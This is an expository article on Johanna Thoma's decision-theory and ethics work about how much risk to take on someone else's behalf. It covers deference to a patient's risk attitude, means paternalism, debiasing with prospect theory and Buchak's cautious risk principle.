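# Johanna Thoma on taking risks on behalf of others

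## The question and three answers to it

Johanna Thoma is a decision theorist who holds the chair of ethics at the University of Bayreuth. In 2023, while an associate professor at the London School of Economics, she published a survey of the question of how much risk to take when the consequences fall on somebody else, which doctors, parents, trustees and health ministries often face.

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (Thoma 2023) starts from a view, shared by a growing number of decision theorists, that two people can agree about what matters to the person concerned, how much it matters, and how likely each option is to bring it about, and still choose differently without either making a mistake. On this view, the obvious advice to someone deciding for another person, which is to work out these things and choose accordingly, is incomplete.

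### Two treatments

In her example, a patient with a life-threatening condition has to choose between two treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten the patient's life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise doesn't shorten it at all. Neither treatment affects the patient's quality of life, and the patient values every remaining year equally.

The expected loss (the sum of each possible loss times its probability) is 2 years under Treatment 1 and 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 years under Treatment 2. A risk-neutral patient, who ranks options by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes and ignores how spread out those outcomes are, takes Treatment 2 because its expected loss is smaller by 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. But a patient might well prefer Treatment 1, since ten weeks of expected life seems a small amount to give up to rule out losing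 18 years.

People often turn down gambles over money because a second thousand pounds would do less for them than the first. Their caution then reflects how they value the outcomes. The example rules out this explanation of the patient's caution by stipulating that every year counts the same, which leaves pure risk aversion. Thoma claims that both the cautious patient and the risk-neutral one seem rational. Accepting this means accepting permissiveness under risk, the thesis that more than one risk attitude is rational for the same valuation of outcomes. A sceptic can reply that anyone who picks Treatment 1 must value the years unequally after all. Thoma asks what follows for those who accept the thesis, and doesn't try to refute the sceptic.

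Real treatments change the quality of life as well as its length, so health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight years of life by the quality of health in them. The scale is supposed to be cardinal, meaning that losing two QALYs is twice as bad as losing one. If it is, the example also applies to QALYs, and a patient can be cautious about them just as about years of life.

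### How decision theory makes room for caution

The standard theory of rational choice, expected utility theory, has an agent assign a number, a utility, to each outcome and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted sum:

EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

Many moral philosophers take utility in the theory to measure only how much the agent values an outcome. On that reading, the theory can't accommodate the cautious patient's preference. Losing two years has a utility of −2 and losing eighteen has a utility of −18, so the expected utility is −2 for Treatment 1 and −1.8 for Treatment 2, which makes Treatment 2 the better choice.

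One can instead let the utility function reflect the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose the cautious patient's utility for losing 18 years is −24 instead of −18, while that for losing 2 years stays at −2. Treatment 2 now scores 0.1 × −24 = −2.4, so Treatment 1, at −2, is better. This leaves the mathematics of the theory unchanged, which is an advantage for anyone who finds its axioms compelling. But utility no longer measures value, because the figure of −24 combines how bad the patient thinks the loss is with how much the patient dislikes gambling on it. This approach also can't represent some patterns of caution. In the puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people give up a better gamble to secure a certain prize but accept the same extra risk when no option is certain, and no utility function yields both choices.

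Lara Buchak, a philosopher whose work recurs throughout Thoma's, gives the risk attitude a place of its own. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory of 2013 adds a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight. For an option with two possible outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, the formula is:

REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The agent starts with the worst possible outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r. If r(p) = p, the weight is the probability itself, and the formula matches expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse. Treatment 2 has a worst outcome of −18 and a 0.9 probability of 0. Since r(0.9) is 0.81, it scores −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42, while Treatment 1 scores −2 because its outcome is certain. This patient would accept a certain loss of up to almost three and a half years to avoid a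 gamble with an expected loss of 1.8. A much less risk-averse patient could also prefer Treatment 1, which scores higher whenever r(0.9) is below 16/18, or about 0.89.

With more than two outcomes, the formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the gain in utility at each step up to the best, weighting each gain by r of the probability of getting at least that far. Utility can again measure value, since r represents the risk attitude. To allow this, Buchak relaxes an axiom of the standard theory. She holds that her theory also makes sense of the Allais choices, though Thoma has questioned this in earlier work.

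A third approach treats caution as part of what the agent values. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley let agents attach utility to chances as well as to outcomes. A patient can then give a 10% chance of losing 18 years its own disvalue, which needn't be a tenth of the disvalue of the loss. If the patient rates that chance at −2.5, Treatment 1 is the better option. Paul Weirich keeps the ordinary expected value of −1.8 and subtracts a separate amount for the option's riskiness. If that amount is above 0.2, Treatment 1 is again better. Weirich allows different degrees of caution but rules out a taste for risk, so the approaches differ in which risk attitudes they permit. They also differ over whether a risk attitude belongs to a person's ends or only to the way the person pursues them, and Thoma's view of deference depends on this second difference.

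### Choosing for someone else

Thoma considers a simplified case in which someone else chooses for a single patient (her word for anyone on whose behalf another person chooses, in medicine or elsewhere). The patient's valuation of outcomes and risk attitude are both known. The decision-maker agrees with the patient on the probabilities and values the outcomes as the patient does, either out of deference or because the patient's valuation seems correct. The only open question is which risk attitude the decision-maker should apply.

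Considering only one patient avoids a complication. Suppose that ten patients all prefer Treatment 1. A health authority could give it to all of them, and they would lose 20 years in total. Or it could adopt a scheme under which exactly one of the ten, picked at random, loses 18 years and the others lose nothing. Under the scheme each patient faces the odds of Treatment 2, so each would prefer the first policy, even though the group is certain to lose two fewer years under the scheme. One could object that the scheme puts the whole loss on one person, but Thoma cites work by Simon Blessenohl in which such clashes arise even where the standard arguments against following everyone's prior preferences do not apply. Anyone who thinks we should respect each person's risk attitude has to face these cases eventually, but it is useful to know first whether we should respect it when there is only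 one person to consider.

She distinguishes three answers. The permissive answer is that the decision-maker may use any rational risk attitude, including their own. This claim about choosing for others goes beyond permissiveness under risk, which concerns what is rational when choosing for oneself. The required answer is that the decision-maker must use one particular risk attitude, whatever the patient's is. This might be risk neutrality or the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The deferential answer is that the decision-maker should use the patient's own risk attitude, or a best estimate of it after taking reasonable steps to find out.

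Suppose a cautious patient would choose Treatment 1, but the patient's sister, who is making the decision, would choose Treatment 2 in the same position. The sister must choose Treatment 1 under the deferential answer and may choose either treatment under the permissive answer. Under the required answer, she must choose Treatment 2 if the prescribed attitude is risk neutrality and Treatment 1 if it is great caution, whatever the patient would have wanted. For someone who thinks that only one risk attitude is rational, the permissive answer becomes a version of the required one, because "any rational attitude" then means just that one.

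Intermediate positions are possible, and the right answer may vary with the kind of case. Thoma distinguishes standing in for someone from merely trying to serve their interests. The sister stands in for the patient, who would ordinarily have made the choice and may even have left instructions. An official who decides which drugs a health service will fund also tries to serve patients' interests, but that decision was never the patients' to make. A duty to defer is more plausible for the sister than for the official.

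The choice of answer already affects cost-benefit analysis. An analyst can measure how people rank the gambles a policy would expose them to and use those rankings, which is close to the deferential answer. Or the analyst can measure how much people value the outcomes and take the average, as health economists often do with QALYs, which amounts to imposing risk neutrality on everyone.

### What people think and what they do

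Philosophers' intuitions differ. Buchak (2017) thinks we see ourselves as bound to defer to another person's risk attitude when we know it. Luc Bovens finds it reasonable to choose more cautiously for other people than they would choose for themselves, even if their own choices would be ideally rational and fully informed. Both agree that one should lean towards caution when the person's attitude is unknown. Thoma concludes that appealing directly to intuition won't help much, and turns to how people behave.

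The studies she draws on conflict as well. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, reviewed and pooled experiments on whether people take more risk for others than for themselves. Some studies had found a shift towards risk, some a shift towards caution and some no shift. The average difference was d = 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation, according to Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*. But Mayiwar reports that in hypothetical scenarios with high stakes, the pooled studies had effects between −0.66 and −0.78, much larger and in the opposite direction. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 effects from 49 studies with 7,576 participants and found no overall difference, though people were more cautious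 for others in medical decisions and took more risk for others in interpersonal ones.

Newer experiments haven't settled whether people are more cautious when choosing for others. Mayiwar asked 1,337 people in Norway, including financial advisers and hospital leaders, to choose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for a client or colleague, and found no consistent difference across four experiments. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, suspected that earlier designs had made it too easy for participants not to care, since they had nothing to lose when choosing for a stranger. In their experiment, participants could either keep money or put it into a lottery for the other person. The most common pattern was greater caution for others, but individuals varied widely and a significant fraction were plainly selfish.

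These averages are weaker evidence about deference than one might expect. The average difference between choosing for oneself and choosing for others would be about zero if everybody deferred perfectly to recipients drawn from the same population as the choosers, but also if everybody ignored the recipient and chose as they would for themselves. Thoma picks out a more informative result from Polman and Wu's analysis, which is that people's predictions of what others would choose bear little relation to what they choose for them. *I can take the risk, but you should be safe* (Stone and colleagues, 2013) supports this. Its participants' choices for others followed what is socially valued, which meant caution about physical safety and boldness in romance, even when they had predicted the other person's choice correctly. Wrong predictions alone therefore don't explain why people's choices for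 others differ from what those others would choose.

Thoma infers from this that people do not hold themselves to a strong norm of deference. They also do not reliably choose more cautiously for others or apply the attitude to risk they use for themselves. We can therefore avoid the conclusion that people regularly fail in their obligations when they take risks for others only if we accept the permissive answer.

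That counts for something, but not much, because people fail to meet many genuine obligations and the experiments rarely isolate the attitude she is asking about. When someone picks a safe sum of money for a stranger, the choice may reflect pure risk aversion or a belief that the first few pounds matter most. The usual method, which Agranov and colleagues also follow, estimates a single curved utility function for money and so doesn't separate the two.

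### "On my watch"

Bovens offers an argument for the decision-maker's freedom as well as an intuition. *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects* (2014) is about a social planner who has to rank policies with uncertain effects on people's well-being. In one example, a person faces an even chance of utility 16 or utility 4. These utilities already reflect the person's own risk attitude, so the person is indifferent between this gamble and a certain 10. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve had argued that the planner therefore has strong reason not to rank the certain 10 above the gamble.

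Bovens disagrees, and gives a formula that lets the planner add some caution to the person's own. At one setting, the planner takes the square root of each utility, averages the roots and squares the result: (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2)² = 9. This planner values the gamble the same as a certain 9, and so would accept a certain 9.5 on the person's behalf, although the person would rather gamble.

Bovens justifies the planner's extra caution by appealing to how decent people react when things go wrong. People who gamble for themselves and lose can accept the result and take responsibility for it. It is harder to come to terms with having gambled and lost for someone else. The planner may therefore tell the people affected that their wish to take the risk is quite understandable, and that the planner might well take it too in their place, but cannot let so bad an outcome happen "on my watch". Bovens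 claims only that this extra caution is permissible, not that it is obligatory.

Thoma first responds by asking what role the planner's distress plays in Bovens's argument. If the distress matters because it is bad for the planner, it most naturally belongs among the outcomes, since a bad result for the patient is then also a bad result for the planner, who counts both. But then the planner is no longer choosing purely on the patient's behalf. Bovens also wants an argument about risk attitudes, and this would not be one. Thoma suggests that the distress is better read as fitting, and its fittingness as a sign that the risk attitude is the decision-maker's to choose.

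On that reading the argument licenses more than Bovens asked for. If the choice of risk attitude belongs to the decision-maker, it is unclear why only attitudes more cautious than the patient's should be reasonable. Thoma borrows a case for daring from Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, who argues that it is sometimes permissible to take a riskier option for another person even when its expected value is lower, and that this is easiest to justify when all the options are bad. Imagine a patient who can have a certain future of severe pain, or a treatment that will probably shorten that future but might end the pain. The patient leans towards the certain option. A decision-maker could say, in words that mirror Bovens's, that they can't let it happen on their watch that the patient never even had a chance of a minimally decent life. (Hecht means the argument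 only for patients whose risk attitude is unknown. The extension is Thoma's.)

Bovens could reply that it is fitting to feel worse about losing a gamble for somebody than about declining one for them, and that the freedom extends only as far as that difference in feeling. Polman and Wu consider a similar psychological explanation, that causing a bad outcome for another person produces stronger emotions than causing a good one. This is plausible as a general tendency, but much less so when the safe option is itself dreadful. Those are exactly the cases in which daring looks defensible, so Thoma's objection still holds in the cases that matter most.

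The argument also depends on who is choosing. Bovens writes about a planner, who would be responsible for the gamble because nobody else had chosen to take it. A sister who carries out the patient's known wish to gamble is less responsible if it turns out badly, because the patient has already accepted the risk.

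## Deference and paternalism when the person's attitude is known

The sister knows that the patient would choose Treatment 1, the certain loss of two years. Whether she has to choose it too depends on why we defer to other people's wishes. The reasons are easiest to see in a case without risk. Suppose the patient would rather spend four more years at home than five in hospital, both certain, and the sister thinks this is a mistake.

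She might defer because doing so is good for the patient. On some theories of well-being, what is good for a person is getting what they want, so the years at home are better for the patient because the patient prefers them. On other theories, people can be wrong about their own good. But they usually judge it better than anyone else can, so the patient's preference is still good evidence of it.

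Or she might defer even though she is sure the patient is wrong. Many people think that respect for a patient's autonomy demands this, especially from someone who stands in for the patient. An official who funds hospitals doesn't stand in for individual patients, but liberals commonly hold that the state should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life, and deferring to citizens' own values is one way to do that.

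Someone who accepts none of these reasons will see no need to defer about risk either. Thoma asks whether people who accept at least one of them should treat the patient's caution in the same way as the patient's preference for home.

### Ends and means

Thoma argues in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* that the answer depends on what a risk attitude is. For Stefánsson and Bradley, the patient's wish to avoid a 10% chance of losing 18 years is a desire like the wish to be at home, except that it concerns a chance instead of an outcome. The patient cares about the chance for its own sake. Weirich's account is similar in this respect. In Buchak's theory, by contrast, the utilities of outcomes already cover everything the patient cares about for its own sake, which here is years of life, and the risk function describes how the patient goes about getting them.

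Thoma illustrates the difference with a gamble that pays off. The sister picks Treatment 2 against the patient's wishes, and the patient loses no years. If Buchak is right about risk attitudes, the patient got everything they wanted, though they would have gone about it differently. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, the patient did miss out on something, because they valued not running that risk and the sister made them run it.

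On the view that a risk attitude is a way of valuing chances, all the reasons for deferring to a person's other values apply to their risk attitude too. If what I value makes up my good, or is the best evidence of it, the same is true of the chances I value. It would also be odd for the sister to respect the patient's autonomy about where to live but not about which risks to run, when the patient cares about both in the same way.

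If a person's risk attitude is only a way of pursuing their ends, the appeal to the patient's good no longer applies. That appeal was about what the patient wants for its own sake, and the sister is pursuing exactly that, in a way that would have been rational for the patient too. Buchak's own work seems to have moved in this direction. In 2017 she held that a person's risk attitude helps determine which gambles are in that person's interest. But in 2021 she and Jacob Nebel published an account on which it is indeterminate which of two gambles is better for a person when reasonable risk attitudes disagree about them, whatever that person's own attitude.

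The appeal to autonomy is harder to dismiss. A surgeon who cures someone by operating without their consent gives them the health they wanted but still wrongs them. Likewise, the sister's gamble may turn out well and leave the patient's ends unharmed, but the patient might still have a complaint about how she pursued them.

Thoma gives the trivial example of choosing between two heads of lettuce in a supermarket that are alike in every way you care about. You take the one on the left, as you always do when two equally good things lie side by side. This habit is an attitude to means. Someone who shops for you and takes the one on the right doesn't disrespect you, and had no good reason to copy your habit. If risk attitudes are like this, nobody has a duty to defer to them.

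Risk attitudes differ from the lettuce habit in at least one way. The habit only breaks a tie, and you wouldn't mind having the other lettuce. The cautious patient would mind having Treatment 2, and is willing to give up ten weeks of expected life to avoid it. Thoma doesn't claim that risk attitudes are as arbitrary as the habit, and considers two ways they could matter more while still being about means. They might be character traits that are important to who someone is. Or, as Murray and Buchak argued in 2019, they might resemble plans or resolutions, in which a person has decided how much weight to give to the chances of better and worse outcomes.

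Thoma has doubts about how far this helps. People are under some rational pressure to stick to their own resolutions, but on Michael Bratman's account that pressure comes from the aim of governing oneself, and the sister doesn't govern herself by keeping the patient's resolutions. Thoma also credits Ittay Nissan-Rozen with a more general worry. Patients want the people who act for them to pursue their ends, but it isn't obvious that they want them to copy their way of pursuing those ends. A cautious person might welcome a more daring representative, or at least put up with one. In the July 2022 preprint of the survey, Thoma concludes that an argument from autonomy or neutrality has doubtful prospects if risk attitudes concern only means.

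Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, is more confident that doctors should defer. He grants that doctors needn't imitate every feature of how their patients decide, such as agonising or going on gut instinct. But people also have views about their own risk attitudes. Someone who always plays it safe with their health, for example, may wish they didn't. Makins holds that doctors should defer to the risk attitude a patient endorses on reflection. This is meant to work whether risk attitudes concern ends or means, since people can have desires about their risk attitudes even if the attitudes themselves aren't desires.

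The proposal is only useful for patients who have thought about their own caution, and a doctor would have to find out what they think. It could also allow a doctor to overrule a plain refusal to gamble on the ground that the patient wouldn't endorse it on reflection, which is close to the paternalism Makins wants to avoid. Someone can also endorse caution in their own choices and still want a bolder doctor, so the proposal doesn't fully answer Nissan-Rozen. How patients want other people to choose for them matters more. If the patient has told the sister not to gamble, that instruction binds her whether or not risk attitudes are about ends.

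### Cookie Monster and his cousin

Policy-makers face a related question when they correct choices people would otherwise make for themselves. Many economists who dislike paternalism make an exception for policies that help people pursue their own goals. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made such policies popular, want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, calls this approach means paternalism, because it overrides how people pursue their goals without changing the goals themselves.

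A policy-maker can defend paternalism only by knowing what someone's goals are and having a better way to reach them. Suppose two roads lead equally well to a traveller's destination, and neither has any other attraction. She would take the left one, but a policy-maker makes her take the right one. This respects her goal but does nothing to advance it, so the policy-maker should have left her alone.

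Thoma argues that people with the same ends can often rationally pursue them differently when choosing under risk. Her example is Cookie Monster, who gets the same pleasure from every cookie and wants each one equally, however many he has already eaten. He prefers 47 cookies for certain to an even chance of 0 or 100, although the gamble has an expected value of 50. He would switch to the gamble only if the certain amount fell below 45. His cousin, Cookie Aficionado, also values all cookies equally, but she prefers the gamble to 47 certain cookies and would be indifferent between it and 50. Thoma finds it intuitively clear that both are rational.

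Expected utility theory can accommodate both of them, as it could the cautious patient. If zero cookies have a utility of 0 and 100 cookies a utility of 100, then 45 cookies have a utility of 50 for Cookie Monster and 45 for his cousin. Both satisfy the axioms, but Cookie Monster's utilities reflect his caution as well as how much he values cookies.

Suppose we choose the gamble for Cookie Monster. We have respected how he values cookies and overridden only his way of pursuing them. But his way was as rational as his cousin's, so we can't claim to have served his goals better than he would have. Thoma calls this "pure risk paternalism" in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (Thoma 2025). She traces the term to her survey, though the main text of the 2022 preprint doesn't contain it.

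### Debiasing with prospect theory

Cookie Monster's choices are consistent, but means paternalists are more interested in people whose choices fit no utility function, such as those who make the Allais choices. Many economists think cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes such people best. It treats outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and assigns each a basic utility. A multiplier, λ, makes losses count for more than gains of the same size. A weighting function turns probabilities into decision weights, so a small chance of a terrible outcome can get more weight than its probability.

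In 2001 Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker proposed using prospect theory to correct people's choices, a method Thoma describes as "debiasing". The economist observes how someone chooses between gambles and fits prospect theory to those choices to estimate the person's basic utilities, loss aversion (λ) and decision weights. The economist then discards λ and the weights as biases and calculates expected utility from the basic utilities and the actual probabilities. Under this proposal, policy should serve the resulting preferences.

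Suppose an economist does this for a cautious patient whose choices over many gambles violate expected utility theory. In the best-fitting version of prospect theory, each lost year has a basic utility of −1, λ is 2, and a 10% chance of the worst outcome has a decision weight of 0.15. Treatment 1 scores 2 × −2 = −4 and Treatment 2 scores 0.15 × 2 × −18 = −5.4, which matches the patient's preference for Treatment 1. When the economist drops λ and replaces the decision weight with the 10% probability, the scores become −2 and −1.8, so the economist concludes that Treatment 2 is better by the patient's own lights.

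Thoma accepts for the sake of argument that expected utility theory is the right theory of rationality, that prospect theory correctly describes how people choose, and that paternalism about means is sometimes acceptable. She still has two objections to the method.

Basic utility may not measure a person's ends. Two people could make exactly the same choices, so that the same model fits both, even though one cares only about how much money they end up with and the other also cares, for its own sake, about the probability of making no loss. Debiasing disregards that further concern. An economist could redescribe the outcomes to include it, but couldn't tell from choices alone whose outcomes need redescribing. The loss-aversion parameter λ raises a similar difficulty, because some people may really care more about losses than about gains, while others have only reacted to how the options were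 presented.

Even when a person cares only about outcomes, their basic utility may partly reflect their caution about risk, as Cookie Monster's utility does in expected utility theory. A 2007 study by Mohammed Abdellaoui and colleagues provides some evidence against this. They found that utilities estimated with prospect theory agreed with people's judgements about outcomes when no risk was involved, but they tested only monetary gambles with two outcomes, both gains. Thoma concludes that policy-makers will rarely be confident enough about someone's ends to intervene. Better data could weaken this objection to intervening.

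Better data wouldn't answer Thoma's other objection, which applies even if basic utility measures a person's ends perfectly. Ranking gambles by their expected basic utility imposes risk neutrality about what people value, and expected utility theory doesn't require that. Defenders of debiasing can reply that, unlike Cookie Monster, the people they want to help violate the axioms, so there is a mistake to correct. Thoma agrees that there is a mistake, but debiasing treats the whole difference between these people and a risk-neutral person as mistaken. That would make sense only if they had all been trying to be risk-neutral and failing, which is very unlikely given how much risk attitudes vary. Many people would probably remain somewhat cautious after making their choices consistent.

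Her alternative is to look for the expected utility model that most closely fits the person's actual preferences. For the patient, this might be a model in which losing 18 years has a utility of −27 and losing 2 years has a utility of −2. Treatment 2 then has an expected utility of 0.1 × −27 = −2.7, and Treatment 1 remains the better option. No such model can reproduce all the patient's choices, because together they violate the axioms.

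Thoma's later paper *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) raises a problem for this alternative. It is about people whose attitudes are too vague or unsettled to determine how they should become consistent. In her version of the Allais puzzle, people first choose between €250 million for certain and a gamble that pays €1.25 billion with a probability of 10%, nothing with a probability of 1%, and otherwise the same €250 million. Many take the certain sum. They also choose between an 11% chance of €250 million and a 10% chance of €1.25 billion, and here many of the same people choose the larger prize.

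Under expected utility theory, the person can keep either preference but not both. They can become consistent by being more cautious in the choice between the two long shots or less cautious about the certain €250 million. Thoma hypothesizes that often no psychological fact about them determines which solution is truer to their attitude. Each solution changes one of the two choices, so the number of changes doesn't decide between them either. With more data, one model will usually fit slightly better than the rest, but the difference may not correspond to anything in their attitudes.

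For economists who want to keep deferring to people's own attitudes, Thoma suggests a framework by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that leaves some comparisons open. She had already defended it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2021). An economist who uses it sets aside clear mistakes, such as choices based on false beliefs, and then ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. If someone's choice between chocolate and bananas depends on where the cafeteria puts them, it is indeterminate which is better for that person. The sister may be in the same position. If the patient's caution is unsettled, she knows a range of attitudes, and deference can rule out only a treatment that is worse on all of them.

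### A duty or a default

The two roads and the two lettuces are nearly the same case. In both, someone would choose the left of two equally good means, and somebody else chooses the one on the right for them. In the preprint of *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, the preference for the left gives other people no good reason to follow it, but in *Merely Means Paternalist?* a policy-maker who overrides it goes wrong. Thoma is unlikely to have changed her mind in between, because the preprint is dated 22 July 2022 and the journal received the other paper four days later, although she revised it the following year.

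One difference is that the traveller would have chosen for herself if the policy-maker had left her alone, so the policy-maker needs a reason to interfere. Someone buying lettuce for you has to choose one or the other. A default against interference therefore protects the traveller but doesn't apply to the lettuce, and it doesn't imply that a preference for the left lettuce has any moral importance. It doesn't apply to the sister either, if she is choosing only because the patient can't.

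This removes some of the conflict, but Thoma doesn't limit paternalism to interference. She thinks a policy can be paternalistic without reducing people's freedom if it fails to defer to their judgement on matters that are theirs to judge. She also suggests that a special kind of liberal neutrality might forbid policy-makers to impose any one rational way of pursuing a good life. The preprint also discusses this idea, but sceptically.

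Her 2025 paper offers a better way to reconcile them. Thoma concedes that the case against deference is more promising if risk attitudes are only about means. But someone still has to choose a risk attitude, and without a positive reason for a different one, deferring to the patients' own is "a good non-arbitrary default". She adds that people can feel very strongly about the risks of treatments that might change their lives, which makes an arbitrary choice hard to defend. In a note, she describes the survey as arguing that reasons such as autonomy may still extend to risk attitudes that concern only means. This description is more favorable to deference than the preprint, which she wrote about six months before the journal accepted *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*.

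Such a default fits what Thoma says in both earlier papers, and it covers the sister as well as the policy-maker. It also makes sense for anyone who is unsure what risk attitudes are. Thoma thinks real people may have both kinds, and that the two will be hard to tell apart in practice. If the patient's caution is an end, overriding it deprives the patient of something they value. If it is only about means, following it is still a rational way to pursue what the patient wants. The sister therefore has a reason to choose Treatment 1 even if she can't tell which kind of caution the patient has.

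But reasons too weak to override a duty can still override a default. Bovens's planner, who can't let a disaster happen "on my watch", might have such a reason. So might the health authority with ten cautious patients, since the group loses two years of life if the authority follows their wishes.

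## What to assume when the person's attitude is unknown or ignored

Now suppose the patient is unconscious and has never said or done anything to show how they feel about risk. The sister knows that they value every year equally, but not how much expected life they would give up to avoid a gamble, so she needs a default. Buchak and Bovens recommend caution in such cases. Health economists mostly apply risk neutrality, even where they could have asked people about risk.

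### The case for caution

Buchak's 2017 risk principle combines the deferential answer with a version of the required one. It holds that we should choose for someone using their own risk attitude if we know it, and otherwise assume they have the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Buchak counts fewer attitudes as reasonable than as rational. For example, someone who considered only the worst possible outcome, however unlikely, might be consistent but wouldn't be reasonable.

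Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a painful shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either for yourself but should choose ice for the acquaintance. If you were buying him ice cream and didn't know which flavour he likes, it would help to know that most people prefer chocolate. But she thinks that knowing most people would risk the heat doesn't justify choosing it for him if a sizeable minority wouldn't.

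This default can be very cautious. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports that Buchak thinks it reasonable to care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. In her theory, this makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. Suppose a patient can have either two more years of life for certain or an even chance of ten years or none. The gamble scores 1/6 × 10, or about 1.7 years. A decision-maker who didn't know the patient's attitude would therefore have to choose the two years, although the gamble offers five in expectation.

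Buchak originally argued that no reasonable person could fault us for being too cautious on their behalf, as long as we stay within reason, whereas some reasonable people could fault us for being less cautious. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma objects that Buchak doesn't explain this asymmetry. The patient who got two years might well complain about losing an even chance of ten years.

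In 2017, Buchak wrote that we owe the person a justification whenever another choice would have turned out better, and a stronger one if they end up badly off. If heat leaves the acquaintance in agony, the chance that he had a spasm is a poor excuse, but if ice leaves him in moderate pain that heat would have relieved, the risk of agony is a good one. This is plausible for the shoulder, but the person could still object to a cautious choice, since Buchak accepts that missing a good outcome also calls for some justification. Her view also doesn't explain why people who end up badly off are owed a stronger justification.

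Buchak now concedes the gap. The abstract of her *Jack Smart Lecture*, given at the Australian National University in July 2026, describes the cautious principle as one that "lacks justification and contains a puzzling asymmetry". Her solution, first proposed in an unpublished 2021 manuscript, is to treat the choice as a problem of fair distribution. The patient has several possible future selves, and a gamble makes some of them better off and others worse off. If we should give priority to the worse off when we distribute things among people, we should do the same among these selves. The self with the pulled muscle would be the worst off, so we should choose ice.

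Thoma replies that this argument would also require us to override known attitudes, which the risk principle forbids. A patient who would happily risk the heat also has a possible future self in agony. If that self's claim justifies caution when we don't know the patient's attitude, it should also justify caution when we do.

Buchak could answer that patients may waive the claims of their own worst-off selves. We let people give up their own comfort, but not other people's, for a chance of something better, presumably because the self who loses is the same person who agreed to the gamble. But the more importance we give this fact, the less a patient's possible selves resemble separate people with competing claims, and the argument for caution relied on that resemblance. Buchak (2026) proposed a single schema for known and unknown attitudes in a conference talk in the same month as the lecture,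 so she may have a better answer.

Thoma also points out that the argument from future selves begs the question if it is meant to support Buchak's 2017 argument for giving priority to the worse off. In that argument, Buchak imagined people choosing a social arrangement without knowing their own place in it, and used the risk principle to decide how cautious they should be. She now holds that the risk principle and priority for the worse off support each other. That may satisfy people who already find both attractive, but it gives a utilitarian no reason to accept either.

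The principle matters most for decisions about future generations, whose risk attitudes nobody can know. Buchak infers from it that climate policy should be very cautious. Mogensen doubts that respect for people's risk attitudes can support this. Applying a risk function to someone's prospects requires that they have a level of well-being in every possible outcome. But climate policy affects who will be born, and people have no level of well-being in outcomes where they never exist. A planner could instead apply a cautious attitude to the total well-being of everyone, but would then no longer be respecting anyone's attitude to the risks they personally face.

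### Vulnerable people

The claim that nobody could fault caution is least plausible when the safe option is itself dreadful. Hecht defends daring on behalf of patients whose risk attitude is unknown, which directly challenges the risk principle. As Thoma describes it, Hecht's view permits a gamble if it might lift someone above the threshold of a minimally decent life, to which they are entitled. Suppose that such a life begins at a well-being of 10. The safe option guarantees 4, while the gamble offers a 20% chance of 12 and otherwise leaves the person at 1. The gamble has an expected value of 3.2, so both caution and neutrality favour the safe option, but Hecht's view would allow the gamble. She looks for a justification the person can accept however the gamble turns out, and someone left at 1 could at least be told that nothing else offered any chance of a decent life.

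Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, thinks vulnerability calls for more caution. He writes about companies and development agencies whose projects, such as dams, expose people in poor countries to risk. He argues that those people should take part in the decision, because outsiders can't measure risk attitudes reliably, the attitudes vary from one area of life to another, and a large project may change them. Where they can't take part, his "Vulnerability Veto" requires the company or agency to be risk averse about losses to the most vulnerable.

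He gives two main reasons. The first is that an agency has incentives to take more risk than the people affected would want, and those people have incentives to seem less cautious than they are. The second is that losses can persist, because a shock that a richer household would recover from can trap a poor one in chronic poverty.

Hecht and Jonker disagree less than they seem to. Jonker is mainly worried about people who could lose what little security they have, and Hecht about people for whom every option is bad. A family that can barely feed itself has good reason to avoid a gamble that could ruin it. For a family that is already destitute and will stay so under the safe option, the same concern for basic needs can favour gambling. A cautious default suits the first family much better than the second.

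Each argument may also rest partly on the value of outcomes rather than on risk attitudes. Permanent poverty is a greater loss than one bad year, so a risk-neutral agency that counted the whole loss would already try hard to avoid it. And if reaching a decent life has special value, Hecht's gamble may be better in expectation than it appears from the numbers. Jonker's point about incentives avoids this problem. If agencies predictably take too much risk with other people's lives, a rule that leans towards caution corrects for it. But this supports only some degree of caution, and Jonker admits that it is unclear how much is best.

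### One attitude for a whole group

*Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* summarises an unpublished 2021 manuscript by Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat, who use social choice theory, the study of how to choose for groups. They argue that people who choose for others should at least sometimes apply a single risk attitude to everyone, either neutral or averse. Otherwise these decision-makers will have to violate one of two plausible conditions. The first is that if everyone affected prefers one option, the decision-maker should prefer it too. The second is that the decision-maker should never choose an option when another is certain to produce more total well-being and distribute it more equally.

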